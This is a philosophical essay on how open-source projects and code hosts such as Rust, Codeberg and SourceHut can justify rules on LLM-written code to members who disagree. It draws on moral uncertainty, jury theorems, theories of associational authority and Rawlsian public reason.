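A project may need a rule while its members are still unsure. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that people should treat moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts. Homeowners insure against fires that probably won't happen, because a fire would cost them so much. Similarly, someone who thinks using LLMs is probably acceptable might still avoid them if being mistaken would mean doing something very wrong.

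The three philosophers call the strength of the reasons for an option its choiceworthiness. When different moral views can be compared, they recommend the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. This is the average of the scores that the moral views give the option, weighted by the probability that each view is right.

Suppose Ana and Ben have both settled on a 55% probability that using LLMs is wrong. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

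| Policy | Score if using LLMs is wrong (55%) | Score if it is acceptable (45%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 10 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Permit | 0 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Permit with disclosure | 4 | 8 | 5.8 |

Disclosure scores 4 if using LLMs is wrong, because members who object can at least avoid reviewing AI-written patches. It scores 8 if using them is acceptable, and no higher because contributors do some needless paperwork. Its expected score is (0.55 × 4) + (0.45 × 8) = 5.8, the highest of the three options.

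With these scores, disclosure is the best policy for anyone who is between about 33% and 57% confident that LLM use is wrong. Ana would have chosen a ban at her original 90%, and Ben would have chosen to permit LLMs without conditions at his original 20%. The scores rate policies rather than LLM use, so someone who is sure that using LLMs is wrong could still give a ban a low score if she thinks members should decide for themselves.

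The table also assumes that permitting LLMs when their use is wrong is exactly as bad as banning them when their use is acceptable. Ana might think the first mistake is three times as bad as the second, because it harms authors and the climate. Ben might think the second is three times as bad as the first, because it shuts out disabled contributors and delays fixes for users. A reader can test how much this matters by multiplying all the scores in one column by three.

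| Policy | Equal stakes | Stakes tripled if LLM use is wrong | Stakes tripled if it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 5.5 | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| Permit | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Permit with disclosure | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.0 |

Each policy comes first once, although the probabilities never change.

Critics argue that any comparison of stakes across moral views is arbitrary. One view might measure everything in hours saved and tonnes of carbon dioxide, while another treats training without consent as a violation of rights that no number of saved hours can offset. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord count this among the most serious problems for their approach. Where comparison fails, they treat moral views like voters in an election. Under one such method, the Borda rule, a policy gets 2 points for each view that ranks it first, 1 for second and 0 for last. We multiply these points by each view's probability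 and add up the results. The totals are 1.1 for a ban, 1.0 for disclosure and 0.9 for permission, so the ban now wins.

A simple way to avoid comparing stakes across moral views is to follow whichever view seems most probable. Someone 55% confident in a view that favors a ban would then support the ban and give the other 45% no weight. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that people who follow this rule will sometimes make a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative according to every moral view they find at all plausible. The Borda rule and several other methods that avoid comparing stakes have the same problem.

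Since the comparison is hard to make and avoiding it has serious drawbacks, such a table is more useful for finding which numbers members disagree about than for choosing a policy. It can also show that a compromise isn't automatically safe. Someone who thinks disclosure does nothing for authors or the climate might score it 1 instead of 4, and disclosure's expected score would then fall to 4.15, the lowest in the first table.

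### Whether a majority is likely to be right

Members might hope that a vote will show which answer is more likely to be correct. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose a group votes on two options, one of which is correct, and members vote independently, each with the same probability, greater than 50%, of choosing correctly. Then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and this probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

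For 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the probability that a majority is right is about 84%. This is the sum of the chances of getting exactly 51 correct votes, exactly 52, and so on up to 101.

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 45% | 16% | under 0.1% |

If voters do slightly worse than a coin toss, adding more of them makes the outcome worse. It is hard to measure how often a project's members are right on a moral question because there is no independent check on their answers, which is also why moral experts are hard to identify.

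The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. A secret ballot prevents people from copying each other's votes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), votes are still correlated when voters share evidence, concepts or other influences. Suppose each of the 101 voters adopts the opinion of one of five bloggers, who have about 20 followers each and are each right 55% of the time. The majority is then right only if at least three of the bloggers are, which has a probability of 59% rather than 84%.

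Whether votes are independent makes a great difference to how a losing voter should respond. Suppose a ban passes by 60 votes to 41. If the voters were independent and each 55% reliable, the result would favour the majority's answer by odds of about 45 to 1, enough to make an undecided person 98% confident of it. If the voters had instead copied five independent bloggers, each 55% reliable, who split three to two, the odds would be 11 to 9, and that person should be only 55% confident.

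Group loyalty has a similar effect, because a member who votes with her friends or her employer adds no evidence beyond theirs. Kelly repeats the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that nearly all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a technical distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those who had studied at Harvard rejected it. Presumably they did not all reach these conclusions independently. Some projects likewise borrowed wording for their AI policies from other projects, so the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues collected represent fewer than 281 independent judgements.

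Debate makes members' opinions less independent, but it usually makes members better informed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the overall effect on their competence tends to be positive. Debate can also spread misleading evidence or give a few confident people too much influence. Members could guard against this by writing down their opinions privately before the debate.

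Finally, the theorem applies only if one option is correct before anybody votes. If Ana and Ben merely have conflicting attitudes to LLMs, it may make no sense to call a voter right 55% of the time. But a standard that members already share can supply a correct answer, so the answer doesn't have to be a moral fact that holds whatever anyone thinks. Members could use a vote to pool their judgements about whether a ban follows from the project's founding principles, or about a factual question, such as whether AI-written patches take up more of reviewers' time than they save. Everyone has to be answering the same question, though. If some members vote on whether LLMs are immoral, others on whether a ban is enforceable, and the rest on what would be convenient for them, there is no single answer for the majority to be right about.

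## What gives a voluntary community authority over its members

Even if Ben's project bans AI after an honest debate, and the vote makes it 98% likely that the ban is right, Ben can still ask what entitles the voters to decide for him. Estlund asks experts, "what makes you boss?", and it is fair to ask majorities the same question.

Philosophers have mostly asked this question about states. When Athens condemned Socrates to death, he refused to escape, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* finds the beginnings of several later theories in his reasons. He argued that he had agreed to obey the city's laws by living there for so long, that he owed Athens his upbringing, and that disregarding his sentence would be free-riding on his fellow citizens. In 1748, David Hume objected to the idea that living somewhere implies consent. He wrote that a man carried onto a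 ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard when he could only leave by jumping into the sea.

Developers join Debian by choice and can resign by email. The worst Debian can do to them is refuse their work, close their accounts and end their membership, whereas a state can tax and imprison people. A shared project therefore needs less justification for its rules than a state does, but it still needs some, especially when members have given it years of work.

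### Consent and fair play

The simplest justification is that members agreed to the rules when they joined. Joining is a definite act, and people can decline to do it, so a project can appeal to consent more convincingly than Athens could.

Nobody who joined before LLMs existed agreed to a rule about them. A project can reply that its members agreed to a way of making rules, as Debian's developers did by joining a project that settles disputes by ballot. This works only up to a point, because accepting a procedure doesn't mean accepting everything it might produce. If a chess club voted that its members must be vegetarians, a member could fairly object that she had joined to play chess. A rule about how people write code for a software project is much closer to what they signed up for than a rule against using LLMs in their day jobs would be. Consent also does little to explain why a rule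 would bind someone who sends Gentoo a single patch and has never joined the project.

A member can have a duty of fair play without having promised anything. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who restrict their own freedom for a joint enterprise "have a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*). If reviewers rely on contributors to describe their patches honestly, a contributor who benefits from the other contributors' honesty owes them honesty in return.

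Robert Nozick objected with a story about 365 neighbours. Some of them set up a public address system and assign everyone a day to play records, read the news and tell stories over it. You have sometimes enjoyed listening from your window, and now it is your turn. Nozick thought you had no duty to give up your day, since you never asked for the entertainment. A. John Simmons later distinguished benefits that people merely receive from those they accept. A contributor has to seek out a project's code and its reviewers, so she accepts most of the benefits she gets.

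*Political Obligation as Fair Play* answers six objections to basing citizens' duties on the principle of fair play. Only Nozick's would reject the principle altogether. The other five accept it where it properly applies, but deny that it applies to the state. A group whose members knowingly work together under common rules is about the best example of where it does apply.

But fair play supports some AI rules better than others. If members keep generated code out so that reviewers can trust what they read, someone who secretly submits it exploits the trust the others created. It is less clear what she owes to colleagues who abstain to protect the climate, since their restraint isn't part of what she gained by joining. Members who never wanted to use AI also give up nothing under a ban, so they can't say they gave up as much as she would by following it.

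### The freedom to exclude

A community can also appeal to its members' freedom to choose whom they work with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* includes in this freedom a right to exclude people, a right to leave, and a right of organisations to run their own affairs. John Stuart Mill wrote of a right "to choose the society most acceptable to us". The political theorist Stuart White argued in 1997 that the right to exclude makes an association its members' own. People who want to write an operating system entirely by hand can't do so together if they have to accept code from anyone who offers it.

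Brownlee, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, thinks Mill was wrong about family, friends and acquaintances. Brownlee argues that people have fundamental social needs, and that their right to have those needs met comes before anyone's right to choose whom they associate with. If everyone exercised a right to avoid the same person, that person could not live a decent life. This objection is weaker against software projects, because hardly anyone needs a particular project to accept their code. The objection is stronger if most of a contributor's friends are in the project, or if the project is one of the few places where a disabled person can work with others.

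The right to exclude also doesn't give contributors a duty to follow a project's rules. It allows Zig's maintainers to refuse a patch, as a householder may turn away a visitor, but someone who never enters the house has no duty to obey the householder. Maintainers who can't detect AI use need contributors to follow the rule even when no one is checking. To show that contributors have a duty to do so, the maintainers have to appeal to consent or fair play. They can point out that the contributor asked them to accept her work, knowing their terms.

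### An equal say

If members made the rule by voting, they can also defend its authority on the grounds that everyone had an equal say. Christiano, in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, argues that a democratic assembly publicly treats people as equals by giving each an equal say in decisions, and that someone who disobeys its laws puts her own judgement above her fellow citizens'. In a passage quoted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Judgments of Superiority* (2016), he describes this as "treating myself like a god or the others like children".

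Ten explains in *The Limits of Democratic Authority* that, on this view, citizens must obey even a mistaken decision unless it violates public equality. A majority could not, for example, take away the minority's votes. Waldron similarly defends majority voting because it gives each person's view as much weight as possible without giving anyone else's less.

*Judgments of Superiority*, an extract from Jason Brennan's book *Against Democracy*, rejects Christiano's argument. People often know more than their colleagues about something, and acting on that knowledge need not be an insult. Another critic, Joseph Raz, thinks democracy is justified "only if it leads, by and large, to good government". In *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, Marmor replies that legitimacy depends on both the soundness of a decision and the fairness of the procedure. This view is more plausible than either extreme.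 A fair vote should carry some weight, though not decisive weight, with a losing member even if she is sure that the majority is wrong.

Christiano's argument is about political societies, whose members have roughly equal stakes in how they live together. Members of a shared project may have unequal stakes, since one may have fixed a typo and another may have maintained the installer for 15 years. Many projects don't hold votes. A contributor who joins a project run by its founder knows that she will have no say, and can hardly complain that the founder treats her as a child. Voting strengthens an association's claim to obedience, but an association can have some authority without it. A vote also does little to justify the result to people who must live with it but could not take part.

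### Whether the right to leave is enough

Chandran Kukathas argues in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) that a group has authority over its members only because they go along with it, so the right they most need is the right to leave. If they have that right, the group may live by rules that outsiders consider unjust. Kukathas accepts that members may lose a great deal by leaving, but thinks they can still be free to leave. He does require a wider society that will take them in. This view would let a software project adopt almost any AI policy, from a total ban to compulsory use of coding agents, as long as contributors could go elsewhere.

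Free software seems to suit this theory unusually well because it gives dissatisfied members an option that citizens of a country lack. Anyone who dislikes a project's direction may copy all its code and continue separately, which programmers call forking.

However, a fork copies only the code. The name, the website, the users who install updates automatically and the colleagues who understand the code's oddities usually stay with the original project. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry distinguished several kinds of loss that people face when they leave a group. Some are part of no longer belonging, such as losing the right to call oneself a Debian developer. Others arise because former colleagues exercise their own freedom to avoid the person who left. Barry thought a group could justly let people bear both of these, but not losses it had no right to impose, such as getting a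 former member dismissed from an unrelated job. By this standard, most of what a contributor loses by leaving over an AI policy is not unjust, even though the loss is real.

Susan Okin's objection to Kukathas is harder to answer. She pointed out in 2002 that girls in strict religious communities often receive less schooling and marry early, so the people with most reason to leave may be the least able to. Many also want to stay and be treated better. The same is true of a contributor who has put 15 years into a project and wants to change its position on AI. Telling her that she can fork the project does not address her complaint.

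Leaving can also make it harder for those who stay to change anything. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two responses to an organisation that is getting worse, which are leaving (exit) and pressing for change (voice). If the members who care most leave first, as parents who care most about education may take their children out of a failing school, the organisation loses its best critics. A project that bans AI may lose the members who would have argued for a milder rule, and one that welcomes AI may lose those who would have insisted on careful review. Loyalty can prevent this because loyal members stay and argue for longer.

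### Amish church districts

The Amish have made collective decisions about technology for more than a century. They are a Christian group of about 400,000 people, almost all in North America, who live in church districts of roughly 20 to 40 families. Each district follows an *Ordnung*, a mostly unwritten set of rules on matters such as dress, electricity and vehicles. Few of these rules forbid a technology outright. Most Amish may ride in a neighbour's car but not own one, and many may use a telephone in a shed by the road but not in the house. They judge a device largely by what it would do to the community, and some Rust contributors judge LLMs the same way.

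Amish people join the church by adult baptism, usually in their late teens or early twenties, when they promise to follow the *Ordnung*, the church's rules. Those who never join haven't broken a promise, and the church doesn't shun them. Baptised members meet twice a year, before communion, to review the rules and say whether they agree. Serious disagreement can delay communion until the members resolve it. Members therefore renew their consent regularly, including to rules on devices that did not exist when they were baptised. No software project discussed so far asks its members to do this.

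Amish districts also reach different decisions. Some allow solar panels or tractors, while the strictest refuse indoor plumbing. A family that finds its district too strict can sometimes move to another and remain Amish, just as a programmer who dislikes Gentoo's policy can contribute to Debian.

A baptised member who breaks the rules and won't repent may face shunning. Practices vary, but other members may refuse to eat at the same table with her, do business with her or accept a lift from her. In the strictest districts, this can last for life. Andrew Yoder, an Ohio farmer, left his district in the 1940s for a church that allowed cars so he could drive his disabled daughter to medical appointments. His former church shunned him, and in 1947 a jury awarded him $5,000 in damages.

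Shunning members who leave makes the original promise more serious, but it also makes it hard to tell whether those who stay do so willingly. Amish children usually leave school after the eighth grade, at about 14, and by the time they choose baptism almost everyone they know is Amish. They consent far more explicitly than programmers who join a software project, but they have much more to lose by refusing. The programmers can leave easily but may never have clearly agreed to anything.

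### Codeberg's vote

Codeberg's decision of July 2026 tests all of these arguments, because the people who voted were a small fraction of the people it affected. According to Codeberg's *Bylaws* (unofficial English translation), the members' assembly approves the hosting site's terms of use by simple majority. Members discussed the proposals live and then had 14 days to vote. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reported that voting closed on 22 July with 358 in favour of changing the terms, 144 against and 14 abstentions.

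The new clause bars users from sharing projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools. The stated reasons are that the copyright status of such projects is unclear and that they have few safeguards against harmful code. Borisov notes in *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* that the clause makes no exception for code that a person has since reviewed.

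Codeberg published informal guidelines that are milder than the clause. Projects with an active community or a substantial history from before LLMs are unlikely to be affected, and moderators will probably tolerate small experiments. Projects may no longer be welcome if agents create them autonomously, if developers rely heavily on LLMs to write and maintain them, or if they use far more storage and computing than their contributors could need for work done by hand. Codeberg promised not to scan the site for AI-written code or delete projects in bulk.

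Of the Codeberg members who voted for or against banning "slopcoded" projects, 71% supported the ban. Turnout was about 50%, so supporters made up roughly 35% of the members who could vote. Holwerda (2026), in *Codeberg's programmer user base overwhelmingly votes to ban slopcoded projects*, incorrectly wrote that over 70% of Codeberg's members had voted for the ban. Most of Codeberg's users could not vote.

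| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Registered accounts, late 2025 | over 200,000 |
| Paying members, 2026 | 1,691 |
| Members who could vote, July 2026 | 1,030 |
| Members who voted | 516 |
| Members who voted for the ban | 358 |

Only about one Codeberg account in 200 could have belonged to an eligible voter. This figure is rough, because the number of eligible voters is estimated from the turnout and the count of accounts presumably includes duplicate and inactive ones. Several hundred people and companies also paid for a supporting membership, which carries no vote.

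Users were free to join, however. Codeberg offers active membership, which includes a vote, from €24 a year to people who contribute to free software, and the bylaws allow a reduced fee of €12 for those with little money. The fee is low, but users had to know about the proposal to have a reason to join. The blogger マリウス, in *I Regret Migrating to Codeberg*, dates the proposal to 29 June, just over three weeks before voting closed. マリウス, who writes all code by hand and so had no project at risk, learned of the change from a banner on the site after it was decided. The same assembly also restricted cryptocurrency projects, and マリウス feared that each ban would set a precedent for the next.

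The 144 members who voted against the ban have strong reasons to accept the result. When they joined the association, they accepted bylaws that let a majority set the terms, and they had the same vote as everyone else. The bylaws also let 100 members demand an extraordinary assembly, so the losing side is large enough to call for another debate if it finds new arguments. These reasons have little force for a user who had no vote, so in her case the association has to rely mainly on its freedom to choose what it hosts.

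### Neutral infrastructure or a community's own house

In *Codeberg Divides*, Ronacher (2026), who created the Python web framework Flask, accepts that Codeberg was entirely within its rights. But he needs a code host to be predictable and reasonably neutral towards the free software it hosts, not necessarily democratic. He argues that a democratic host without a clear constitution can be less predictable and neutral than a corporation, because a majority can decide at any time that some projects and people no longer belong.

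The association's best reply is that it never offered neutral infrastructure. Codeberg describes itself as a place for people to improve software together, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* already explained that the site is not a "general-purpose code forge", requires free licences for public work and restricts private storage. Members and donors pay for the servers, and a type of drive that cost €700 a few years ago now costs €3,700. Codeberg doesn't want to spend donations on what it calls "ghost projects", which have one developer and almost no users but use as many resources as some of the largest community projects.

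マリウス suggested charging for heavy use or putting AI-written projects on separate servers with quotas. Charging would conflict with Codeberg's policy of giving every free project an equal chance whether or not its developers can pay. But quotas might have worked, and Codeberg could already refuse service to anyone whose use of resources it considered unreasonable. The cost of storage therefore doesn't explain why the rule should depend on who or what wrote the code. Codeberg has to justify that distinction by appealing to its mission of supporting human collaboration.

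It is debatable whether the ban fits that mission. The bylaws commit the association to promoting the creation, distribution and preservation of free software, and a program that Claude wrote can carry a free licence. Changing the bylaws takes a two-thirds majority, while changing the terms takes only a simple majority. The ban received 69% of all votes cast, enough to pass under either rule. But a narrower majority could have changed what the site hosts without changing the association's declared purpose, which supports Ronacher's complaint about the lack of a clear constitution.

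Ronacher is also right that it is hard to predict how the clause will apply. He could not say what percentage of his recent projects AI had written. A popular project written mostly with an LLM seems to break the clause, yet such projects appear on both the list of those unlikely to be affected and the list of those that may be unwelcome. Leniency is kind to their developers but leaves them dependent on the moderators' judgement. Ronacher would have preferred either a complete ban or rules aimed directly at spam and heavy use of resources. He also expected people with moderate views to leave, which is Hirschman's worry about exit.

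### Power, dependence and changes to the rules

How much a host owes its users depends partly on where else they can go. GitHub hosts so much of the world's software that マリウス compares it to public infrastructure. If GitHub excluded AI-written projects, their developers would lose access to most potential contributors. Developers whose projects Codeberg turns away can move them to GitHub or install Forgejo, the free program that runs Codeberg, on their own server. Codeberg can therefore be more selective than GitHub without doing anyone the same harm.

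This could change if other hosts adopt the same rule. In August, a month after Codeberg, SourceHut (2026) announced a stricter rule that covers any original content written with the help of generative AI. Each host is free to set such a rule, but together they leave fewer options for developers who want both AI tools and a host independent of the large corporations.

Dependence also grows with time. Zig's *Migrating from GitHub to Codeberg* (2025) announced the language's move after ten years on GitHub. Zig itself bans LLM output, so Codeberg's new terms suit it. A project that made the same move but relied on coding agents would have had to consider moving again eight months later. Its developers would have chosen Codeberg under the old terms, and if they left, they would have to move the code, update links and retrain contributors again because the association had changed those terms.

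SourceHut did more to limit this burden, although its staff made the decision themselves after a public discussion. They gave two weeks' notice before the rule applied to new projects and promised not to enforce it retroactively. Existing projects may stay if their future development complies. Those that want to keep using AI must leave, but they have no fixed deadline and get help planning the move. A user could have had more say at SourceHut, where she could join the discussion, than at Codeberg, where she first heard of the vote after it was over.

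Codeberg could have shown its banner in June instead of July, with a link to the proposal and an invitation to comment or join. Users would still have had no right to the association's servers, but they could have told its members before the vote about projects that the rule would harm. Giving every Codeberg account a vote would not be a good solution, because anyone can register for free, and people who had never donated money or time could then decide how to spend other people's donations.

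## Which reasons can justify a rule to members who disagree

Codeberg's members had the right to decide what their servers host, but a member who voted against the ban can still want a reason for it that makes sense to her. Rust contributors spent the spring of 2026 arguing about what kind of reason that could be.

### Two starting points at Rust

Nelson posted a draft policy on 17 April in *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust*, under the GitHub username jyn514 (2026). Members had already exchanged more than 3,000 chat messages about LLMs without reaching agreement. Nelson therefore asked commenters to keep four topics out of the thread: the long-term social or economic impact of LLMs, their environmental impact, the copyright status of their output, and moral judgements about people who use them. Nelson considered these topics important but thought they belonged elsewhere, and asked the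 moderators to help enforce the limits.

The list allowed some moral arguments, such as the claim that companies should ask authors before training on their work. It barred commenters from condemning people who use LLMs, and it excluded the climate objection completely, along with most arguments about jobs.

davidtwco, who co-leads Rust's compiler team, noticed that people were reading the draft in two ways, and described them in a review comment to the Rust Project. Some members start from the view that using LLMs is unethical, so they want to prohibit all use and regard anything less as a compromise. davidtwco called this the "ethical framing". Others start from Rust's habit of letting people choose their own tools, and want to restrict a tool only if it harms the project's work, for example by exhausting reviewers or lowering the quality of the compiler. This is the "pragmatic framing".

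Members could support the same draft for pragmatic or ethical reasons, which made it easier to agree on but could cause trouble later. If reviewers found that AI-written patches now caused them few problems, a member with pragmatic reasons would think this justified relaxing the rule. A colleague who objected on ethical grounds, and had already given up a total ban, would think people were asking her to give up even more. Outsiders might also mistake permission for approval. davidtwco wanted the policy to state a pragmatic basis, and Nelson agreed and added a section on motivation.

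The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* now begins its justification with the lack of consensus on AI, then lists two values that members share: building a community of deep experts, and building an inclusive community where everyone feels welcome and respected. It also lists facts that both sides accept, for example that many people find LLM-generated code and writing deeply unpleasant to read, and that many find LLMs a significant help in learning.

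### The British English argument

davidtwco defended the pragmatic framing with a deliberately silly example. Suppose a contributor has a strong moral conviction that Rust should reject anything not written in British English, because British English is objectively correct and there is a King who will confirm it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A contributor sincerely makes a moral demand, and other contributors reject it.
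2. The project has no judge whom both sides accept, and hardly anyone wants to argue the question out.
3. If the project adopts the demand anyway, it prescribes a correct view for contributors to hold.
4. Every prescribed view drives away some people who disagree, and these losses add up as more views become policy.
5. So moral demands are not a tenable basis for policy in a project whose contributors disagree about most things.
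6. The project should therefore restrict something only if it affects the project's ability to do its job.

The argument depends on Rust's size and age. davidtwco thought a much younger Rust might have been able to adopt moral stances, but more than 200 people now build it, and valued contributors already disagree on almost any issue.

The example also makes the argument look stronger than it is, because nobody suffers when a programmer writes "color". Tom (2026), in an email to another developer of the Haskell programming language, suggested the harder case of software developed with child labour. If a contributor asked Rust to refuse such code, few people would call the demand untenable just because somebody else rejected it. A defender of the argument could answer that almost every contributor already opposes child labour, so Rust would lose hardly anyone by banning it. But then the objection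 to a moral rule would depend on how many people reject it, and a project would have to count them.

The second step is also weaker than it seems. Rust has no agreed judge of how many wasted review hours justify a restriction either, yet its teams adopted a restriction. Evidence can narrow a dispute about hours more easily than a dispute about complicity, but in both cases people must eventually decide while some still disagree.

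As for the fourth step, a permissive policy can drive people away too. Several occasional contributors wrote that they had held back from Rust because it seemed to support LLMs, while Turbo87, who works on Rust's package registry, pointed out that a ban would drive away people who see benefits in moderate use. Nelson counted the opinions people had sent privately and found only three members unhappy with the draft, all of whom wanted it less strict. Nelson admitted that the sample probably leaned towards supporters, and nikomatsakis replied that such figures were in some ways worse than no data. Nobody knows which policy would drive away more contributors.

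The British English argument gives a project good reason not to turn a moral demand into a rule merely because someone feels strongly about it, but it doesn't justify ignoring the reasons behind the demand.

### Public reason

John Rawls addressed a similar problem in *Political Liberalism* (1993), where he asked how a state could make laws for citizens who will never agree about religion or the meaning of life. He thought that free societies always produce such disagreement, even among reasonable people, because evidence is complicated and people weigh it differently and have different experiences. His solution was public reason, the idea that binding rules should rest on reasons that all reasonable people subject to them could accept. For example, a Catholic politician can defend religious freedom by arguing that everyone needs it to live by their own conscience. She should not rely only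 on her church's teaching, because many citizens have no reason to accept its authority.

Rawls's successors disagree about whether people must accept a rule for the same reason. Jonathan Quong argues in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that they must, so a justification should draw on values that reasonable citizens share, such as freedom and fairness. Gerald Gaus argues in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011) that each person may have a different reason, as long as everyone has sufficient reason to prefer the rule to no rule on the matter.

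Suppose a project requires contributors to disclose AI use. Ana accepts the rule because she doesn't want to review code from a model trained without consent. Ben accepts it because AI makes particular kinds of mistakes, and reviewers who know AI was used can look for them. Their separate reasons would satisfy Gaus, but Quong would look for a reason that both accept, perhaps that reviewers are entitled to know what they are reviewing.

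davidtwco's worry about the draft is a practical argument for Quong's side. If AI stopped making distinctive mistakes, Ben would lose his reason for the disclosure rule but Ana would keep hers, and they would discover that they had never agreed about its purpose. Yet a project that insists on shared reasons will be able to justify fewer rules.

Nelson asked nikomatsakis whether the draft was so restrictive that it was worse than no policy at all, a question much like Gaus's test. After some thought, nikomatsakis said it was. He feared that it would harm potential contributors and leave people who favour restrictions with no incentive to compromise. On Gaus's theory, one reasonable member with good grounds for this answer is enough to defeat a rule. The draft had banned LLM-written code except for trivial changes. Rust later loosened it by adding an experiment along the lines that another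 compiler team member had proposed.

Gaus's test tends to favour people who want fewer restrictions. With no policy at Rust, Ben could keep using his coding agent, so he needed less from a compromise than Ana did. A reviewer overwhelmed by generated patches might fairly ask why having no rule should be the starting point.

Under both public reason and the pragmatic framing, people should not impose a controversial view on others who reasonably reject it, but public reason still allows moral arguments. Rawls excluded arguments that depend on a whole religion or philosophy of life, such as an argument that God intended only humans to write. The claims that greenhouse gases harm people and that companies should pay for the work they use don't depend on any such doctrine, so Levsen could make most of his case against LLMs in terms that Rawls would have allowed. Rust would need a better reason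 to set the climate objection aside than that it is a moral one.

### Associations may have their own reasons

Rawls would not have held a software project to this standard. He applied public reason only to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, such as who may vote and which religions people may practise. Churches, universities and scientific societies could make internal decisions for what he called nonpublic reasons, so a church could choose its bishops on theological grounds that an atheist would reject.

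Rawls allowed this because people can leave associations more easily than states. Quong applies public reason to a wider range of laws than Rawls did, but he is still concerned with the state. Gaus goes further and applies his test to the everyday moral rules that people enforce by blaming each other. If Ana tells Ben that he had no right to use an LLM, she is claiming some authority over him even though no government is involved.

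Some projects make full use of this freedom. Jane Lusby researched other projects' policies and, according to the summary jyn514 gave alongside the draft, classes Zig's ban as philosophical, rooted in concerns about where original thought comes from. postmarketOS, a Linux-based system for phones, lists ethical reasons with citations, and also forbids people to encourage others to use AI to solve its problems. On Rawls's account, neither project owes its contributors a justification that every reasonable programmer could accept.

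A large project may still have good reason to avoid taking a moral stance on AI. Rust's contributors joined to build a programming language, most of them before anyone asked for their views on AI. If they can work together without settling those views, the project keeps the benefit of everyone's skill. A small group whose members already agree gains much less from avoiding a stance. The case for the pragmatic framing therefore rests on what suits Rust, and a project can have legitimate rules without it.

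### Whether the pragmatic framing takes sides

Cyborus04 objected that a "live and let live" policy grants AI "a moral neutrality that it should not have". In the comments that nikomatsakis collected, another contributor, fee1-dead, reached a similar conclusion less angrily, writing that whatever Rust does may influence people. If Rust adds even a small file of instructions for coding agents, fee1-dead argued, some will conclude that AI can't be so bad. If it says nothing, newcomers will decide under the influence of advertising and the fear of missing out. dianne, who also works on the compiler, didn't expect Rust to condemn AI publicly but thought that official support for AI tools would be a tacit endorsement.

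Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. A government can avoid trying to promote any particular way of life, but its laws will always help some ways of life flourish and others decline. Rust, too, can achieve at most neutrality of aim. Cyborus04 and fee1-dead are right that permission has effects, but so does every alternative, and a policy can't be illegitimate merely because it influences people.

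Aiming to be neutral still doesn't clear a project of responsibility. Suppose a town council refuses to discuss whether a factory's waste is poisoning a village downstream, because councillors disagree about environmental ethics. The council has treated its members evenly, but the villagers have a complaint. If training AI on people's work without their consent is a serious wrong, those people are in a similar position, since most of them have no say in Rust's policy. BennoLossin, a contributor who wants Rust to be neutral, compared the split over AI to programmers' old quarrels about text editors, but those quarrels didn't involve harm to outsiders.

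Philosophers have raised related objections to public reason. Rawls hoped to recommend principles of justice without claiming that they were true. Joseph Raz replied in *Facing Diversity* (1990) that to recommend a theory of justice is to recommend it as true, or at least as sound. People often disagree about justice as stubbornly as they do about religion, so it isn't obvious why the state may act on views about one and not the other. David Enoch adds in *Against Public Reason* (2015) that some reasonable people reject public reason itself. If a principle must be acceptable to all reasonable people, public reason seems to fail its own test. Its defenders can define "reasonable" to exclude anyone who rejects the principle, but that is unlikely to persuade the people excluded.

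Ana can make the same objection at Rust. davidtwco asked about moral rules, "Whose ethical stance is correct?" The view that a project should ignore harm to outsiders when writing its rules is also an ethical stance, and some contributors think it is wrong.

Quong replies to the point about justice that two citizens who disagree about taxation usually both care about fairness, so each can see that the other's argument is relevant. A Buddhist and a Catholic who disagree about salvation may have no common standard. Quong thinks that the state may act on contested views when people share a standard and differ over how to apply it. But this reply doesn't help to keep climate out of Rust's policy, because many people who disagree about LLMs share a standard. nikomatsakis, one of Rust's keenest users of AI, described AI's power usage as a huge problem. marcoieni, who works on Rust's infrastructure,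 tries to limit the environmental impact of AI tools and thinks that what they help him achieve justifies that impact. Both accept that the harm counts and differ from Levsen about how much it counts.

A more modest defence of the pragmatic framing is that more of Rust's contributors may be able to work under it than under any alternative. A project has to use some principle for making rules, and any principle will have opponents.

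Even so, members have to decide what a healthy project is. Rust's policy prioritizes a community of deep experts, but a project that cared more about fixing bugs quickly might accept fewer experts and more agents. Nelson traces part of the motivation to Isaac Asimov's story *Profession*, in which most people learn their trades instantly from tapes and society depends on a few who can think for themselves. Zig cites the same story in explaining its ban. nikomatsakis also worried about Rust's health, but he feared that Rust would distance itself from future contributors, many of whom will code with LLMs.

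Moral objections can also influence a rule indirectly, through the discomfort of the people who hold them. Nelson gave the social and reputational harm of work that "feels" LLM-generated as one reason the policy shouldn't allow any "responsible" use. Some contributors surely dislike such work partly because they think it is wrong. The project can count their discomfort as a harm without deciding whether it is justified, but this favours whoever feels most strongly. Reviewers might also feel uncomfortable with patches from beginners or foreigners, and no decent project would write a rule to spare them that discomfort. So someone has to make a moral judgement about which feelings deserve weight.

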